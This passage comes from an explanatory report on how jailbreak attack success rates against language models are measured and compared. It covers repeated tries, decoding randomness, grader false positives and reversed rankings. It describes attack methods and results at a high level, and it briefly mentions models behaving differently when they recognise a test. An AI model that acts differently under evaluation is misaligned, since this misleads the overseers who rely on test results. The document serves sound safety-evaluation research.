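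We also can't infer much from the 89% about a single try. If the average chance of success on one try is p, the rate over k tries can't be higher than k × p. The average chance must therefore be at least 0.89 ÷ 392, or about 0.2%, and it can't be higher than 89%. The older attack's 31% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from these figures which attack works better on one try. A fairer test would give the older attack 392 tries as well.

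Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the decoding settings mattered. These settings control how randomly a model picks each next word. They sent the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings, about 240,000 answers per model. They also tried two settings more random than any in the original study.

On the 13B model, greater randomness mostly raised the rate of at least one success in 49 tries, rather than the one-try rate. The high rates came mainly from combining random settings with many tries, which partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. On the 7B model, the one-try rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings may have mattered more there.

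Comparing an attack with no attack needs the same care. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks, mostly with about 50 tries per request, but gave the unaltered requests only one try. Their best attack on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on less than 60%. As noted earlier, the unaltered requests reached 83% with 50 tries each. The graders differed, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best attack works better than repetition, and an attack that doesn't work better than repetition hardly improves the attacker's chances.

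Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on 50 AdvBench requests with Vicuna, a small open-weight model.

| Limits on the attacks | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| First attack gets 1 answer per request, second gets up to 25 | 32% | 64% |
| Each attack gets up to 5 answers per request | 66% | 16% |

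With 50 requests, the 50-point gap in the second row is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers also cut the second attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain all of its decline. Even with equal numbers of answers, one attack may need far more computation than the other to prepare its requests.

A tester can also choose between reporting the success rate of an attack's best single version and the share of requests for which at least one version worked. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the second rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher, across two families of attack and three models. The first rate is more relevant to someone who copies a published attack, and the second to someone who keeps trying versions until one works.

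### Selecting the best of several answers

When a tester picks the best of many answers, the same grader may both pick and score the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this method with that of Huang and colleagues, who used a separate model to pick the answer, and found that the separate model gave only slightly lower success rates. This is limited evidence that using one grader for both steps does little to inflate the rate. Huang and colleagues had trained the separate model in the same way as the grader, on similar data, so the two probably shared many mistakes.

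Selection favours answers that the grader mistakenly accepts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If a model gives 50 answers to each request and every one is harmless, the grader will still report a success for

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

of the requests, assuming that its mistakes are independent. The same grader would report only 1% if the model gave one answer to each request. A grader that is accurate enough for single answers can therefore be useless for choosing the best of 50.

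Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. With one answer per request, the rate had been 0% according to all three graders. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model using StrongREJECT's rubric. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition seemed to produce some harmful answers, but more than half of the increase measured by the phrase search was probably false.

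Attacks that generate many answers benefit most when the grader wrongly flags harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after a correction for these errors. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first, because one flagged answer may well be a mistake, but several are less likely to all be mistakes.

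### Graders that err differently on each model

Comparing two models with the same grader can still be unfair, because the grader may make different mistakes on each model's answers. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe models had reported rates of 46% and 60%. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance rate | 50% | 50% |
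| Harmful answers that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Answers that it grades correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Reported compliance rate | 46% | 60% |

The reported rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% for model A and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% for model B. The grader is equally accurate on both models, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong. A larger sample wouldn't help, since it reduces only sampling error.

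With these error rates, the 14-point gap would appear if the models were equally safe, whatever their true compliance rate. If both complied with only 1% of requests, the reported rates would be about 17% and 31%. The less safe model could even appear safer, because model A would have to comply with more than 73% of requests before its reported rate exceeded model B's 60%.

Such differences occur in real tests. In a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack's success rates under a rule-based grader were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model graded the same attack, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reversed their order. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to direct requests was 58% for one model and, as mentioned earlier, 45% for another.

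Different attacks can also affect the same grader differently. One of the attacks tested by Nguyen and colleagues ranked first of eight under the phrase search, with a success rate of 96.0%, but last under the StrongREJECT rubric, with 2.7%. They read the 50 Vicuna answers that a separate scorer had selected and found that 31 only restated the request, without a refusal phrase or any help.

A grader may also refuse to grade some answers. In *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade for only 72.8% of the answers from DBRX, a model with weak safeguards. It often declined to grade harmful answers, so leaving out the ungraded ones could make DBRX look safer. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are harmful and the grader skips 27 of those, the reported rate is 33 out of 73, or 45%, instead of 60%. Kaiyom and colleagues chose two other models as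 graders partly for this reason.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model and each attack, so that a tester can apply the usual correction with the right values for each rate. This requires people to label answers from every model in the comparison, which is expensive but addresses a problem that more automated grading can't solve.

### Two figures called HarmBench

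Rates reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. HELM Safety, a set of tests run by Stanford University, includes HarmBench's requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, HELM Safety sends each request directly and uses its own grader, whereas HarmBench combines the requests with attacks and grades the responses with a classifier built on Llama 2 13B.

HELM also reports a score instead of a compliance rate. In the first version, which Kaiyom and colleagues describe, two language models grade each answer, and the score is the average of their grades on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. If one model grades an answer as harmful and the other grades it as safe, the answer's score falls in between, so subtracting the overall score from 1 doesn't necessarily give the share of harmful answers.

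The next table compares three results based on HarmBench's requests. The November 2025 score for DeepSeek-R1 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

| Test | Attack | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, standard version | None | Score of 0.47 | Score of 0.981 |
| HELM, attack version | Fixed prompts prepared in advance | Not tested | Score of 0.879 |
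| Cisco | Automated search for each request | 100% success rate | 36% success rate |

The HELM scores suggest that Claude almost never complied and that R1 refused about half the time. Cisco's test, which counted a success if any version of an attack worked, suggests that a persistent attacker could get either model to comply with many more requests. Neither result disproves the other, and the tests may have used different versions of each model, which is another reason not to attribute the gap to the attack alone.

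Kaiyom and colleagues isolate that effect better in their own results, because they used the same graders with and without the attack. Scores for nine models were 25.9% lower on average under attack, and some models changed rank. GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-4o mini at refusing direct requests (0.898 against 0.849) but worse at resisting the attack (0.602 against 0.765).

The two kinds of grader may also err in opposite directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) gave the same answers to a dedicated classifier and to general language models. The classifier flagged too many harmless answers, and the language models missed too many harmful ones. If that pattern also holds for the graders in HELM and HarmBench, HELM would make models look safer than HarmBench would, even on identical answers.

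Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), who created HarmBench, found that even changing the maximum length of an answer could change the success rate by up to 30% when the grader searched for set phrases. They fixed the maximum at 512 tokens to make results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader is the underlying problem, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. A fixed maximum doesn't ensure that the grader makes the same mistakes on every model.

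An average over several benchmarks makes differences on any one of them harder to see. R1 averaged 0.87 on HELM's five safety tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91, but on HarmBench alone they scored 0.47 and 0.65. The average also includes a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which nearly every model did well.

### Attacks that succeed against every model

Two rates can be accurate and measure the same thing without showing which model is safer. Kaur points out that if an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, its result doesn't change the odds that a model is unsafe. The benchmark that organisers built from an earlier contest on AI agents had this problem because its attacks succeeded nearly every time against every agent.

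The evidence comes from the difference between the two success rates. In the earlier example, a campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failure divided the odds that the model was unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model complies with 0.1% of requests from a fixed set and an acceptable one with 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 refusals in a row to provide as much evidence. Five independent failures of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones would provide slightly less.

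A test can also fail to distinguish models because its attack hardly works on any of them. If the attack garbles its requests so badly that no model can answer, every model's compliance rate is 0%. Testers can rule this out by trying the attack on a control model known to comply, such as one of the helpful-only versions described earlier.

Testing each model without its safeguards as a control can change the interpretation of a comparison between two companies' models. In an invented example, model A complies with 5% of requests under attack and model B with 10%. Without safeguards, they comply with 10% and 80%. The safeguards therefore stop half of A's harmful answers and seven-eighths of B's, so B has the more effective safeguards even though it complies more often. A government worried about misuse might care more about how often each safeguarded model complies, while a developer choosing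 which safeguards to copy would care more about how much they reduce compliance.

A control has to resemble the target model in other ways. If the control is much more capable, for example, it may understand requests that the target can't. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In either case, an attack could work well on the control but fail on the target for reasons unrelated to safeguards, and the failure would be weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

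### When a rough comparison is enough

Kaur accepts the kind of criticism that Chouldechova and colleagues make of attack success rates, but denies that it makes safety tests nearly worthless. Kaur's defence mainly concerns what one model's result can establish. One could similarly defend rough comparisons by arguing that some differences are too large for plausible grading errors to explain.

Suppose that a grader always catches at least 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags at most 30% of harmless ones, but that its errors may differ between models. If p is the reported rate, then

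lowest possible true rate = (p − 0.3) ÷ 0.7

highest possible true rate = p ÷ 0.7

CAISI reported rates of 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model and 8% for the American models. Under these assumptions, the DeepSeek model's true rate would be at least 91% and the American models' at most 11%, so even a poor grader couldn't have reversed the order. For reported rates of 60% and 46%, however, the first true rate could be as low as 43% and the second as high as 66%, so the order could easily be wrong.

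Even a large gap between two rates can come from a difference in test conditions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rates of 0.3% and 99.4% differ by 99 points, though both are for the same model. If they had come from two companies' models, the gap would look like overwhelming evidence that one model had better safeguards, even though the attack might explain all of it.

Two rates measured under different conditions can sometimes still be compared if it is known which rate the difference raises. Suppose that model A complies with 60% of requests on one try, while model B complies with 20% of the same requests when the tester allows ten tries. More tries can only raise this rate, so model B's one-try rate can't be above 20%. If the grader is reliable, model A is clearly more likely to comply on one try. If model A had been given ten tries and model B only one, the extra tries might have explained model A's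 higher rate.

When the grader changes, rankings are often more stable than the rates themselves. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which compares defences on identical prompts, success rates differed by a factor of two to four between graders, but the direction of the effect was the same for every grader. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents that doesn't concern harmful requests, found that three graders ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order. It cautions that this agreement doesn't show whether the scores are right, since graders can all be too generous or too strict. Rankings aren't always stable either, as the reversed order of Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows.

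A tester can check how stable a ranking is by changing the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) did this for three models. Claude Fable 5 was the most resistant at every threshold, but the other two changed places when the threshold was lenient. The study therefore advises stating the threshold when quoting the comparison between those two.
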